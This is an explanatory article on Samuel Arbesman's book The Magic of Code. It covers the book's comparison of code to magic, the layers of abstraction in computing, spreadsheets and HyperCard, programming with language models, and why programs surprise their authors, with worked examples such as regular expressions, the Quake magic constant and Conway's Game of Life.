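# Samuel Arbesman's "The Magic of Code" on computing, language and AI

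## What is "The Magic of Code", and why does it compare code to magic?

Samuel Arbesman's *The Magic of Code* is a book about computer programming for people who do not program. PublicAffairs published the 304-page book on 10 June 2025. Its main idea is that code, or written instructions that a computer can carry out, resembles a magic spell because putting the right words in the right order makes something happen. Arbesman moves from that comparison to language, biology, philosophy and the history of computing.

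Arbesman has a PhD from Cornell in computational biology, the study of living things with computer models and data. He is scientist in residence at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in technology, and a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. His earlier books are *The Half-Life of Facts*, on how knowledge goes out of date, and *Overcomplicated*, on technology at the limits of comprehension. The first computer he used was a Commodore VIC-20, a cheap home computer from the early 1980s.

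Arbesman has never worked as a professional software developer. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 304*, a podcast interview about the book, he explains that he has mostly programmed for scientific research, on one-person projects, and he suspects that doing it professionally would have made it less fun. His writing on the joys of programming therefore draws on his own small programs rather than on maintaining large systems that businesses depend on.

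The book has three parts, called Code, Thought and Reality. According to *Wired In*, a review by the engineer Matthew Phillips in the Washington Free Beacon, the first part covers what code is and how it developed, and the second covers how programming languages have come to resemble human ones. The third turns to biology, evolution and whether the universe is a simulation. American Scientist (2026) describes the second part slightly differently, as being about how programming trains the mind to notice patterns and stay patient. Both reviews say a beginner can follow the book, and Arbesman's *Show HN*, a July 2025 post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, adds that he included plenty of odd details for experts too.

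### Wonder and the utilitarian stance

Arbesman thinks the public conversation about computing has gone wrong. He told The Jim Rutt Show that people tend to be reflexively hostile to technology, worried about it, or ignorant of it. He grants that much of the worry is reasonable, but as a child he delighted in early Macintoshes, fractals (shapes that keep revealing detail however closely one looks) and SimCity, a city simulation game. He wrote the book to bring back that delight and encourage a healthier relationship with computers. On Hacker News, he proposed wonder as a middle ground between utopian and dystopian books about technology. In a line from the book quoted by American Scientist, he calls it "a love letter to the computer, in all its glory and implications".

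According to the publisher's description, a more civic reason to read *The Magic of Code* is that code can deepen social divisions and people can use it as a weapon, so it is too important to leave to the technology industry. This civic aim fits with inspiring wonder if wonder makes outsiders curious enough to learn how computers work, as Arbesman seems to expect.

Arbesman also wants people to see computing as a liberal art. The book calls computation "almost a liberal art", and *The “Why” of Code*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, says computing should be one. He argues that anyone who takes computing seriously ends up asking about logic, language, how people think and what life is. His online reading list, *The Humanistic Computation Project* (2025), gathers books, essays and courses that take this approach, including a good deal of history.

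The fullest argument for this view is in *Computation as Philology*, an essay Arbesman wrote while working on the book. Philology, the study of language and old texts, once covered much of what universities now divide among linguistics, history, archaeology and literature. Arbesman argues that computation could bring fields together in the same way. He acknowledges that all knowledge may be connected, as the biologist E. O. Wilson held, in which case computing is not special. He replies that computation still feels special, and points to programmes at Stanford and Dartmouth that join it to the humanities and sciences. Those programmes show that computing combines well with other subjects, but not that it does so better than, say, statistics or economics, so the objection remains largely unanswered.

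Arbesman distinguishes a utilitarian stance within computing from a wondering one. People with the utilitarian stance want software that does a job, such as running payroll, producing office documents, or supplying the large systems that companies sell to each other. People with the wondering stance play with the machine to see what it will do. In a passage on page 16 of the book, reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), he writes that the two have always existed side by side, and that much of the playful work depends on hardware and software built for utilitarian ends. On The Jim Rutt Show, he gives the examples of early computer games written in the age of punch cards and the strange little websites that some people still build for fun, beneath the big social media platforms.

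The same passage connects this to an older debate about disenchantment, the idea that science and bureaucracy have removed magic from the modern world. The sociologist Max Weber made the idea famous, and the philosopher Charles Taylor took it up. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Arbesman draws on both. He sides with those who think the world never lost its enchantment.

### Code and abstraction

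The traditional first program in many languages is a single line. In Python it is `print("Hello, World!")`, which displays the greeting on the screen when a computer runs it. The line is only text until it runs on a machine that other people have built to respond to it, and many layers of software and hardware lie between the word `print` and the light on the screen.

This layering is called abstraction, which means hiding the details of one layer of a system so that people can build on it without knowing them. Arbesman tells its history from the lowest layer up in the interview with The Jim Rutt Show. The earliest programmers worked with wires and cables. Machine language came next, in which every instruction is a string of zeros and ones (binary). Assembly code followed, giving those instructions short names. Modern languages came last, and a program called a compiler translates them into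 the lower layers.

Adding tax to a price shows what each step saves. A Python programmer writes `total = price + tax`. In assembly code, the same job might take separate instructions to fetch the first number from memory, fetch the second, add them, and store the result. In machine language, those instructions become rows of digits that hardly anyone can read at sight. Even the digits are an abstraction, because a chip contains only voltages, which engineers work hard to make settle into two distinct states.

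Most programmers never look at the lower layers of the systems they build on. Arbesman considers this a great achievement because it lets two or three people build something that would once have needed many. But programmers have trouble when something breaks in a layer they have never studied.

The newest layer is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it write prose and code on request. Lux Capital's *The new alchemy of computer coding* (2025), a newsletter Arbesman's employer sent the day before the book appeared, calls such models "the ultimate abstraction" between people and machines.

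This layering also makes code hard to compare with anything else. Arbesman cites the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called programming a radical novelty, and concedes that the usual comparisons to recipes or LEGO bricks capture only part of it. He still makes comparisons, including the one with magic. Magic fits better than recipes in one respect, because a spell, like a program, is supposed to work by itself once someone has said it, while a recipe needs a cook.

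### Text that acts

The book's central argument is that code lets people control the world with words, as sorcerers do in stories. People have wanted this power for thousands of years, but have had it only since the first digital computers, less than a century ago. "Code is magic made real," as Arbesman puts it in the Next Big Idea Club summary. Code therefore sits somewhere between an idea and a machine. The book calls software "spells of crystallized thought," a phrase quoted in American Scientist. The programmer forms a picture of how something works and fixes it in logic that a computer can run.

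Other kinds of text affect the world too. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, gave the example of religious law, which has governed what millions of people eat. But a law works through people who read it, understand it and decide to obey. A computer runs code without making any such decision, even when the code contains a mistake. This is where code most resembles a spell, since in many stories a spell takes effect exactly as worded, even if the speaker meant something else.

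Programmers compared code to magic long before Arbesman did. Crissman's *Dogma and Ritual* traces the comparison to the opening chapter of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a classic textbook that likens programs to "a sorcerer's spells" and has a wizard on its cover. Cramer's *Words Made Flesh* goes further, arguing that executable code existed centuries before the computer, in magic, Kabbalah (the Jewish mystical tradition), musical composition and experimental poetry. Arbesman makes the more modest claim that the old magic expressed a wish that the computer later fulfilled. His claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require a Kabbalist's procedure for rearranging letters to be the same sort of thing as a running program.

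### Four parallels

Arbesman works the comparison out under four headings, and he went through all of them on The Jim Rutt Show.

He begins with names. In many tales, whoever learns a creature's true name gains power over it. The counterpart in code is the variable, a name that stands for a piece of information. After the line `price = 30`, any later line with access to that name can look up the number or change it. A variable can also hold something more complicated, such as a customer's whole order history, and a programmer who understands how that data is structured can do more with it. Some names carry too much power, such as global variables, which programmers learn to avoid. The parallel is not exact, because a sorcerer has to discover a true name, while a programmer makes one up and could have used `p` instead of `price`.

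The next parallel is the combining of letters. In Kabbalistic legend the right sequence of letters could bring a golem, a figure made of clay, to life. Arbesman's example from computing is the regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a piece of text so that a program can find or replace it. To an outsider these patterns look like random typing. Take this one:

`\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}`

Here `\d` means any digit and the number in braces gives how many, so the pattern matches four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two more digits. Suppose a page contains the sentence "Order 4471: one copy, 304 pages, shipped 2025-06-10". The program reads it from left to right. "4471" has four digits, but a colon follows instead of a hyphen, so the program moves on. "304" has too few digits. Every character of "2025-06-10" fits, so the program picks out the date, and it would find dates the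 same way across ten thousand pages.

The example also shows how literal the magic is. The pattern checks only the shape of the text, so it would accept "2025-99-99", which is not a date, and miss "June 10, 2025", which is. Unlike most spells in stories, such patterns also have to be readable by other people. In an issue of his newsletter, *The Art of Computational Narrative*, Arbesman links to an essay by a programmer who feels like a powerful wizard when writing regular expressions and thinks this is a bad sign, because busy and distracted colleagues will have to read the code later.

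The third parallel is with grimoires, or books of spells. Programmers have long kept manuals and collections of ready-made methods, such as *Numerical Recipes in C*. Arbesman considers the grandest collection to be Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions with snippets of code. Someone who needs to turn a list of lists into one long list in Python will almost certainly find that someone else has already asked how and received a solution. He adds that ChatGPT and similar tools have made such collections less useful. This parallel is probably the most exact of the four, since it extends even to the habit of copying a formula that works without quite knowing why.

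The last is sacrifice, an idea Arbesman got from an audience member at an online discussion. In stories, magic often requires the magician to give up something valuable. Arbesman argues that AI systems require humanity's creative work, which companies feed to them as training data. In the extracts from pages 58 and 59 that brettworks reproduces, he calls these systems "greedy demons, insatiably consuming vast quantities of data". He points to traces of this sacrifice in their output: watermarks from the picture agency Getty on AI-generated images, imitations of particular artists' styles, and copyrighted code with slight changes. He also says that a model needs "Wikipedias worth of writing" to predict the next hundred words, whereas people, at least for now, learn from far fewer examples.

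Rutt thought this parallel was something of a stretch, and it hides a difference. In a ritual, people usually give up something of their own and no longer have it afterwards. An artist whose pictures go into a training set still has the pictures, but may have lost income or control because of somebody else's decision. The word "sacrifice" conveys the loss but obscures who bears it and who agreed to it.

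That question is central to the dispute over copyright, which Arbesman says he doesn't know how to resolve. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that the law has to reward people for creating things but also let their work eventually pass into a common stock that others can draw on. He considers the present term, which in the United States generally runs for seventy years after the creator's death, far too long. He also thinks that AI companies took in everything they could find without much thought for the consequences, but he worries that some of the lawsuits against them will do harm too. Rutt argued that copyright covers the exact words and not the ideas, so an honest court should find that computing statistics from a body of work is fair use. Arbesman did not respond to this argument. The Arts Desk's *Samuel Arbesman*, a review of the book, found that its treatment of training data already felt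 dated, which is hard to avoid in a printed book on a matter still before the courts.

### Unix as an oral tradition

Arbesman's other main comparison is between code and myth. The story of Hercules has no authorised version. Storytellers added to it and cut it, and the versions that audiences liked survived. He sees the same process in Unix, an operating system (the basic software that runs a computer) from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Its makers did not design it for everyone to share, but copies spread, other programmers altered them, and a family of variants developed.

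Open-source programmers publish their source code, the text they wrote, so that others can read it, change it and build on it under a licence. Companies often release only the compiled version, which people can run but cannot easily read or edit. Arbesman sees open source as one example of how all creative work recombines what already exists.

Publishing a program's text is not enough to make it last, Arbesman told The Jim Rutt Show. Greek myths lasted because Greeks recited them and listened to them, and a program disappears if nobody looks after it. Programmers often say that with enough eyes on the code, every bug (a fault that makes a program do something its author didn't intend) becomes easy to find. Arbesman thinks this is true in theory, but in practice one or two unpaid people often maintain a package that much of the internet depends on, and everyone else learns of them when it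 breaks.

In the Next Big Idea Club summary, Arbesman even says that the evolution and upkeep of Greek myth is "no different than Unix". Software is retold as myth is, but it has much less room for variation, a difference that came up in the same podcast conversation. A poet could give Hercules an extra labour without damaging anyone else's poem. Rutt mentioned NumPy, a Python package for mathematics that countless other programs rely on. Its maintainers have to test every change, because changing how it behaves can stop those programs from working.

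### Magic as a craft

Arbesman acknowledges that the analogy has limits. In an earlier newsletter, *Coding as Magic*, he wrote, "Obviously, coding is not sorcery," but added that the parallels are still fun and make people think. Some reviewers of the book were less forgiving of the analogy. Arbesman insists most that the comparison should not make coding seem easy. He points out that magic in stories takes years of study, and a careless word ruins the spell. Programming likewise takes training and precision. In its review, American Scientist highlights the book's portrayal of coding as a craft of persistence, with long stretches of frustration, rather than instant sorcery.

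This partly answers an objection that a programmer raised a decade earlier. In *Programming is not magic*, Stokes (2014) argued that the comparison does harm because it makes programming sound like a mystical gift that some people are born with. Arbesman would reply that wizards have to go to school. But his favourite example, Hogwarts in the Harry Potter books, admits only children born with magical ability, which supports Stokes's objection.

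On The Jim Rutt Show, Arbesman said that magic was never only for an elite, and that anybody could perform humble spells, such as those for finding lost cattle. He would like code to be just as accessible, and he sees the beginnings of this in spreadsheets and in AI tools that write programs on request.

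## What does the book say about AI and programming in plain language?

Arbesman argues that LLMs are fulfilling a hope almost as old as computing, that people who are not programmers should be able to make software for their own use. This is usually called end-user programming. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that building software should not belong to "some sort of scribal elite", as writing did in societies where only a trained few could write. In natural language programming, people describe the program they want in ordinary words, and an LLM turns the description into code.

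Arbesman told Rutt that he is bad at prediction and has no firm view on whether LLMs will be enough without other techniques. He also said he put a lot of history in the book partly because AI changes so fast, while the history will stay the same.

### Spreadsheets and HyperCard

The first widespread tool of this kind, in Arbesman's account, was the spreadsheet. Someone who types `=SUM(B2:B13)` under a column of monthly bills has written an instruction for the computer, which updates the total when a bill changes. In a book passage that Lux Capital reproduces, Arbesman says of people who connect cells with formulas that "whether they realize it or not, they are engaging in a kind of coding".

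Rutt remembered buying an early copy of VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, for an Apple computer. As a young businessman he wanted to model how a company works, and within minutes he was getting further than he had by writing programs in BASIC, a language for beginners. At about four in the morning he tried to save a very large model and found that VisiCalc had left no memory free for saving it.

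Spreadsheets also let people with no training in programming make the mistakes programmers make. Lux Capital's newsletter cites the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, which has documented dozens of serious errors. In one, a bad Excel formula miscalculated the scores of trainee anaesthetists in England and Wales, so hospitals appointed none of them.

Arbesman's favourite example is HyperCard, which came with Macintosh computers from the late 1980s and gave him his first taste of programming. In *Open-Ended Software as Human Beings*, he quotes its developer, Bill Atkinson, who called it "an erector set for building applications". A HyperCard program was a stack of cards, each like a page, with text, pictures and buttons. A beginner could draw a button that led to another card, making something like a small website stored on one machine. Anyone who wanted to go further could program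 the buttons in a readable language called HyperTalk.

Arbesman describes this with a phrase attributed to Seymour Papert, who co-created the children's programming language Logo, "low floors and high ceilings". The floor is how little someone needs to know to begin, and the ceiling is how much they can eventually build. As a boy, Arbesman made a simple password generator in HyperCard. Professionals used HyperCard too, and he believes the first version of Myst, a best-selling computer game of the 1990s, was made with it. When he tried HyperCard again on the Internet Archive, he found it clumsier than he remembered but still impressive.

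Rutt thinks the web killed HyperCard. For a few years the web was nearly as open to amateurs as HyperCard had been, because anyone could look at a page's code, copy it and change it. Arbesman says professional and amateur sites hardly differed in the mid-1990s, whereas the code behind a modern page is impenetrable. TidBITS's *Decades After HyperCard, AI Is Democratizing Development Again* says that, apart from HyperCard's brief success, every attempt to open up development either faded or grew so complex that only professionals could master it. More recent "no-code" products, which let people assemble software from menus and ready-made blocks, remained easy for beginners, but Lux Capital's newsletter points out that users could not leave the maker's "curated sandboxes".

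An LLM seems to remove that limit on what users can build, since it can write in any of the languages that professionals use. But it may not be as easy for beginners as HyperCard. A HyperCard user could see every card and button, while someone who asks an LLM for an app gets pages of code and may not be able to read any of it.

### The app that points to the centre of the galaxy

Most people who want a small program don't want to start a company. Arbesman borrows a phrase from the novelist Robin Sloan, who made a messaging app just for his family and wrote in 2020 that an app can be a home-cooked meal. Arbesman told Rutt that just as people cook at home without hoping to open a restaurant, they should be able to make software for themselves and their loved ones.

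The book's main example is Galactic Compass, an iPhone app released in February 2024 by Arbesman's friend Matt Webb, a technologist who writes the blog Interconnected. The app shows a green arrow that always points to the centre of the Milky Way, about 26,000 light years away. Webb had taught himself to keep track of where the centre was, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying he would end up pointing through the pavement or down a street.

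The arrow is harder to draw than it looks. The centre of the galaxy stays in almost the same place among the stars, but its direction from any place on Earth changes through the day and the year as the Earth turns. The app has to work out that direction from the user's location and the time, then use the phone's sensors to detect how the user is holding the phone and turn the arrow to match.

Webb did not know Swift, the language for iPhone apps. In *Galactic Compass 2*, an August 2026 post on Interconnected, he recalls copying and pasting between ChatGPT and Xcode, Apple's program for building apps. According to the Washington Free Beacon, this took many rounds. The app briefly reached the App Store's chart of top free Travel apps. Webb thinks this was partly because making an app that way was new and partly because people find the arrow comforting. Every few months he gets an email from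 someone grieving or having a hard time who sits outside at night looking at the arrow.

The Free Beacon reports that Arbesman calls this the "accessibility of magic", and its reviewer concludes that anybody with curiosity, patience and a good chatbot could do the same. But in a post quoted by Boing Boing (2024), Webb calls himself "a reasonable engineer" and an amateur designer, and says the new tools have made him passable at the skilled tasks he used to need friends for. He could already think like an engineer and find his way around a professional tool. His app is therefore good evidence that an LLM can help a technical person program in an unfamiliar language, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for someone who has never programmed.

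Webb's experience also complicates the idea that AI spares people from learning. After the first version of the app, he expected to have to handle the rotations himself. Willison (2026) quotes Webb's account of asking ChatGPT to teach him the mathematics rather than write the code. He had not been able to understand quaternions, which describe rotations with four numbers, from books or mathematician friends. ChatGPT answered every question he had, and he learned enough to make the app work.

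### Arithmetic with words

To write Webb's app, ChatGPT had to turn English phrases into suitable code, which requires some way of handling what words mean. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the book illustrates this with the well-known equation king − man + woman = queen.

The sum works because a computer can store a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Suppose each word has only two numbers, the first for whether it implies royalty and the second for whether it implies being male. King is then (1,1), man is (0,1), woman is (0,0) and queen is (1,0). Taking man from king, one position at a time, leaves (1,0), which is royalty without maleness. Adding woman changes nothing, so the answer is (1,0), the vector for queen:

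(1,1) − (0,1) + (0,0) = (1,0)

In a real system each word has hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides what they stand for. A program adjusts them as it processes a large amount of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The result is a latent space, a many-dimensional space in which related words or ideas are near each other. A sum in this space almost never matches a word exactly, so the program finds the nearest one.

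That last step makes the famous result look better than it is. The linguist Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that programs doing these sums usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest word to king − man + woman is often just "king", because the step from man to woman is small compared with the distance between most words. Anna Gladkova and colleagues found in the same year that the method did well on grammatical pairs, such as singular and plural, but badly on others, such as synonyms and opposites. The sum illustrates how position can represent meaning, but it does not show that a model reasons by analogy in general. LLMs also go beyond a single fixed vector per word by adjusting each word's numbers to the sentence around it.

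### Tools for thought

Arbesman is at least as interested in using latent spaces to think as in using them to write code. His chapter on tools for thought covers software that helps people connect and examine ideas. On The Jim Rutt Show, he traced this ambition to a 1945 essay by the American engineer Vannevar Bush, who imagined a desk called the Memex. Its owner would keep documents on microfilm, link them and later follow the links, much as people now do on the web.

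People need such help, Arbesman says, because they can hold only a few things in mind at once and cannot search their memories like a filing cabinet. In a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Sam Arbesman on the magic of code, tools for thought, interdisciplinary ideas* (2025), he applied the same point to science as a whole. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One paper may show that A leads to B and another that B leads to C, but if nobody has read both, nobody knows that A may lead to C. Swanson found cases of this by searching medical databases for keywords. In the best-known case, he combined papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less thick with papers reporting thick blood in Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, and suggested fish oil as a treatment.

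Keyword searches fail when two fields use different words for the same thing. Arbesman saw this on a mailing list for network scientists, where people regularly asked how to measure some property and learned that physicists or sociologists had known how for thirty years. In a latent space, two passages can be close together because their meanings are similar, even if they share no technical terms. Arbesman believes this removes many of the barriers that jargon creates.

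His evidence is a materials science study that he described to Rutt without naming. His description fits a 2019 paper in Nature by Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues. They trained a program to represent words as vectors, using about 3.3 million scientific abstracts and without teaching it any chemistry. They ranked materials by how close the vectors for their names were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. Some of the highest-ranked materials had never appeared in a paper on that subject.

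To test the ranking, the researchers trained the program only on abstracts published before a given year, took its top 50 untested candidates and checked whether scientists later studied them. On average, the candidates were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. This supports Arbesman's claim that old papers contain hints nobody has noticed. But the test counted which materials scientists went on to study, not which ones worked, and the ranking did not show why a material looked promising. Scientists still had to make and measure a material to find out whether it worked.

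Arbesman told Thriving on Overload that he enjoys thinking and wants tools that make him a better thinker. He does not want the machine to take over the thinking. He expects people to keep a role for now in choosing which questions are worth asking, which he calls taste, though he admits that claims about what only humans can do tend to fail quickly. He uses a fairly simple note-taking app and says the best tool is the one a person uses regularly.

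### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra thought that programming in natural language was a mistake. In a 1978 note, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, he argued that formal notation is a help, not a burden, because its rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that ordinary sentences allow. He pointed out that mathematics advanced slowly while people wrote it in words and much faster once they had symbols. He also doubted that a machine that accepted everyday language would make life simpler for its users.

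The date-finding pattern described earlier illustrates his worry. Someone who asks for "all the dates on this page" hasn't said which date formats count or what to do with impossible dates, so whoever writes the pattern has to decide both.

But an LLM now settles many such questions by itself, because it has seen many similar requests and can usually guess what the person would have wanted. Rutt told Arbesman that even early versions of ChatGPT wrote regular expressions well from a plain description, generally on the first or second attempt. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) shows how experienced programmers have shifted on this. The article, by an engineer with decades of experience, discusses a comic whose joke is that a specification precise enough to replace programmers already has a name, "code". He had watched promised replacements repeatedly disappoint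 since the 1980s, and he says he would largely have agreed with the joke until about late 2025.

So Dijkstra was wrong about how much a machine could do with a loose description. His point about ambiguity is harder to dismiss, because the model now makes the decisions the description leaves out, and the user may never see them. Lux Capital's newsletter gives the hypothetical example of someone asking for an app that tracks aeroplanes. Programmers tend to assume, wrongly, that airports never move and that only one airport uses each runway. A user who does not know about the exceptions cannot ask the model to allow for them, and may not notice when it does not.

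*Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (Spinellis, 2026) is much harsher. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means telling an LLM what to build and accepting the code without studying it. Spinellis jokes that non-programmers can build serious applications this way just as non-pilots can land a plane, provided a crash counts as a landing. He says such apps work in a demonstration but fail when a real user does something unexpected, such as typing an emoji into the box for a phone number. However, he is criticizing serious applications. If a home-cooked app for four relatives breaks, they can simply tell the person who made it, so most of his criticism does not undermine the argument for personal software. Dijkstra's precision matters again when other people start to depend on the app.

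### AI-written software in practice

AI now writes a large share of professional code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that Claude writes about 90% of the code for most of its teams. AI companies are unusually keen to use their own products, so this figure is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

Enthusiasts' estimates of the benefit vary widely. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt repeated a software architect's guess that AI had made him thirty times as productive. Rutt put his own gain at about seven times, on a small project he had left entirely to the AI. He had not yet looked at the code and said it might horrify him, so his figure measures speed, not quality.

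Faster coding can also make more work for other people. *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* (Shah and Oram, 2026) reports that people who maintain projects, especially free and open-source ones, complain that widespread AI programming has become a burden. Many of these maintainers work in the small, unpaid teams that Arbesman worries about in his account of open source.

None of this tests Arbesman's hope directly, because it concerns experienced programmers and published software, while an app made for a family of four may never be known outside that family. The evidence for personal software is still mostly testimony. FlowingData quotes a February 2026 New York Times essay by Paul Ford, a programmer and writer, who says he is less valuable than he used to be. He thinks that may be a fair trade if the people who have long told him how hard it is to produce a report or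 update a record can get "the software they deserve".

An LLM can supply the skill that people lacked to make an app, but they may still need permission to run it on a device that another company controls. A HyperCard user could copy a stack onto a floppy disk and hand it to a friend, but an iPhone app has to go through Apple's tools and usually its store. Webb has found that when AI speeds up the work, apps become more personal and more frequent, and releasing one feels more like posting on a blog than launching a website. In a post quoted by Willison, Webb wishes for a web feed of such apps with an "Install" button beside each, then asks, "But install to where?" Ian Bogost likewise argued in The Atlantic in 2026 that platforms still limit personal software.

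### Do programming languages still matter?

Since the book came out, Arbesman has continued to describe AI as a partner in thinking. Case Western Reserve University's *Weatherhead’s Samuel Arbesman discusses computing, AI—and the magic of code* (2025) summarises an appearance that September in which he said that coding is changing now that machines write code. A December 2026 headline in the Spanish magazine Computer Hoy (Venegas, 2026) quotes him as saying that mastery of languages such as Python or JavaScript could become irrelevant. The quote is translated, lacks its original context and is bolder than anything he said in the 2025 interviews, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

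*How to Become a Multilingual Coder*, a letter published by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes a milder version of the claim. The developer who wrote it is much better at Python than JavaScript but now writes plenty of JavaScript with AI's help. The letter says that particular languages are becoming less important, but that learning one still helps people understand the key concepts. Webb's experience with quaternions also supports this view.

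A programming language also brings together the people who use it. Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, expects AI agents, which carry out coding tasks with little supervision, to have two opposing effects on these communities. Agents could help a small community build the shared packages that only large ones can build today. But a programmer who can ask an agent for exactly the package she needs has less reason to help build a common one. The open-source tradition, which Arbesman compares to Greek myth, depends on people reworking shared code as they would retell a shared story, and under Valim's second possibility each programmer would have a private version instead.

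## Why do programs do things their authors did not intend?

Arbesman describes several reasons why programs often surprise the people who write them. The programmer may have made a mistake. Two parts of a program may interfere with each other even though each works on its own. The cause may lie in a lower layer of the system that the programmer has never studied. Or the programmer may have intended every rule without foreseeing what the rules would do together.

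### Bugs and debugging

In a passage quoted by American Scientist, Arbesman writes that many software developers spend much of their time finding and fixing errors. Some are as simple as a missing semicolon, but many are harder to find. He describes the process as "frustration, frustration, and more frustration, followed by enlightenment and insight", after which the developer runs into the next bug.

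A missing semicolon is usually easy to fix, because the compiler can't translate the program and reports the line. Bugs that let the program run are worse. Suppose someone wants to add up twelve monthly bills in Python and writes `range(1, 12)` to count through the months. Python stops just before the second number, so the program counts from 1 to 11 and leaves out December. The total looks plausible, and Python reports no error. To find the mistake, the programmer has to go through the program step by step until it does something she didn't expect.

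Arbesman lists off-by-one errors among the mistakes that make debugging humbling. In his Next Big Idea Club summary, he says that programmers keep learning from debugging how little of a large system they can understand at once.

### Parts that interfere with each other

Arbesman counts global variables, which any part of a program can use or change, among the names with too much power. On The Jim Rutt Show, he explained that a programmer, even the one who created such a variable, may accidentally use it elsewhere, with unexpected consequences.

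Suppose an online shop's program keeps the sales tax rate in a global variable named `rate` and sets it to 0.20. The tax on a 30-dollar book is 6 dollars. Later, another programmer adds a page that shows prices in euros, and she also uses the name `rate`, for an exchange rate of 0.90. Once somebody opens that page, the next customer to buy the book pays 27 dollars in tax. Both calculations are correct on their own, so a tester who checks only the tax calculation will find nothing wrong. Programmers avoid this by using local variables, which other parts of the program cannot change.

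Layers of abstraction can also interfere with each other, and a programmer working on one may not even know the other exists. Arbesman mentions a story from Trey Harris, who ran a university's email system in the 1990s, about emails that would travel only 500 miles. Someone had upgraded the server's operating system, which replaced the mail program with an older version. The older version couldn't interpret some of its settings, so its time limit for reaching another server became zero. In practice, it stopped trying to connect after about three milliseconds. Light travels about 560 miles in that time, roughly the limit users had noticed.

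Nobody who knew only about email could have worked this out. Arbesman's other examples also have physical causes, such as Wi-Fi that depended on the rain and a helium leak from an MRI scanner that affected iPhones. Rutt recalled that his software companies always employed someone who could debug compiler output, one layer below the code that everyone else wrote, but even those specialists had no idea what was happening inside the chip.

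### The magic constant

Code that works correctly can also baffle people, including its author. Arbesman told Rutt that he once wrote a program in Perl, a language that allows very compressed code, and could not understand it the next day. Rutt replaced about 500 lines of his computer game with about 30 that used recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself. He held the whole idea in his head for roughly the fifteen minutes he needed to write it down. No player has reported a bug in the code in six years, but Rutt says the thought of looking at it scares him.

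The Washington Free Beacon mentions a famous example from the book, the "magic constant" `0x5f3759df`. It is used in a fast method of estimating one divided by the square root of a number. Three-dimensional games need this calculation constantly to work out directions and lighting, and the ordinary method was slow on 1990s computers. The fast method became well known through the source code of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game, where a programmer left a baffled obscenity as a comment beside the line that uses the constant.

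To estimate 1/√4, the program goes through these steps:

1. It starts with the 32 binary digits that the computer uses to store 4.0. They are a kind of scientific notation, in which some digits hold a power of two and the rest hold the number that multiplies it.
2. It treats the same digits as an ordinary whole number, which comes to 1,082,130,432.
3. It halves that number, giving 541,065,216.
4. It subtracts the result from the magic constant, which is 1,597,463,007 in decimal. This leaves 1,056,397,791.
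5. It treats the digits of that answer as scientific notation again and gets about 0.4831.

The true answer is 0.5, so the first guess is about 3% too low. The program then applies a standard correction. When x is 4, it multiplies the guess by 1.5 − 2 × guess², which gives about 0.4992.

The trick works because of how the computer stores numbers. When the program treats a number's stored digits as a whole number, the result rises roughly in step with the original number's logarithm, the exponent that two needs to produce that number. Halving a logarithm corresponds to taking a square root, and reversing its sign corresponds to dividing one by the number. Subtracting half the whole number from a constant therefore approximates one divided by the square root. Most of the constant cancels a fixed amount that the storage format adds to every exponent, and the small remainder reduces the approximation's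 error.

The mathematician Chris Lomont analysed the method in 2003 and calculated which constant should give the best first guess. After the correction step, his constant did slightly worse than the original, and he found a better one only through a computer search. So even an expert who understood the method could not get the best constant from theory alone. But the code is only a few lines long, and with enough patience people could explain why it works.

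Arbesman likes such tricks, but he also repeats a principle from *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* that people should write programs for other people to read and only incidentally for machines to run. The magic constant makes code faster but harder to read, and players of "code golf" write hard-to-read code for fun, competing to do a job in as few characters as possible.

### Simple rules with unforeseen results

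Emergence is complex behaviour that arises from many simple parts or rules and is hard to foresee from them. Arbesman's classic example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, all the squares change together according to these rules:

- A live square with two or three live neighbours stays live.
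- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other square is dead at the next step.

A horizontal row of three live squares becomes vertical at the next step. Each end square has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle square has two, so it survives. The dead squares directly above and below the middle each have three, so they become live. At the following step, the row becomes horizontal again.

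Other patterns move. In this one, known as a glider, `O` marks a live square:

```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

Every four steps, the same shape reappears one square down and one square to the right, and on an empty grid this continues forever. The rules contain nothing about movement, and no square ever moves. Observers see a small creature crossing the screen because squares die at one edge of the pattern and become live at the other.

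Conway did not foresee everything the rules would produce. He suspected that no pattern could keep growing forever and offered a 50-dollar prize for a proof either way. In 1970 a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper won it by finding a pattern that sends out a new glider every thirty steps. Kun (2011), in *Cellular Automata*, uses the Game of Life to show how a mathematician's invention can have "properties far surpassing its original conception". *Game of Life*, a textbook chapter from Green Tea Press, adds that the game can in theory carry out any computation a computer can. So no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

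The squares do exactly what Conway's rules require, so none of this is a bug. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram points out that a program has a bug only if it departs from a separate statement of what it should do. But he thinks the deepest bugs have the same cause as emergence.

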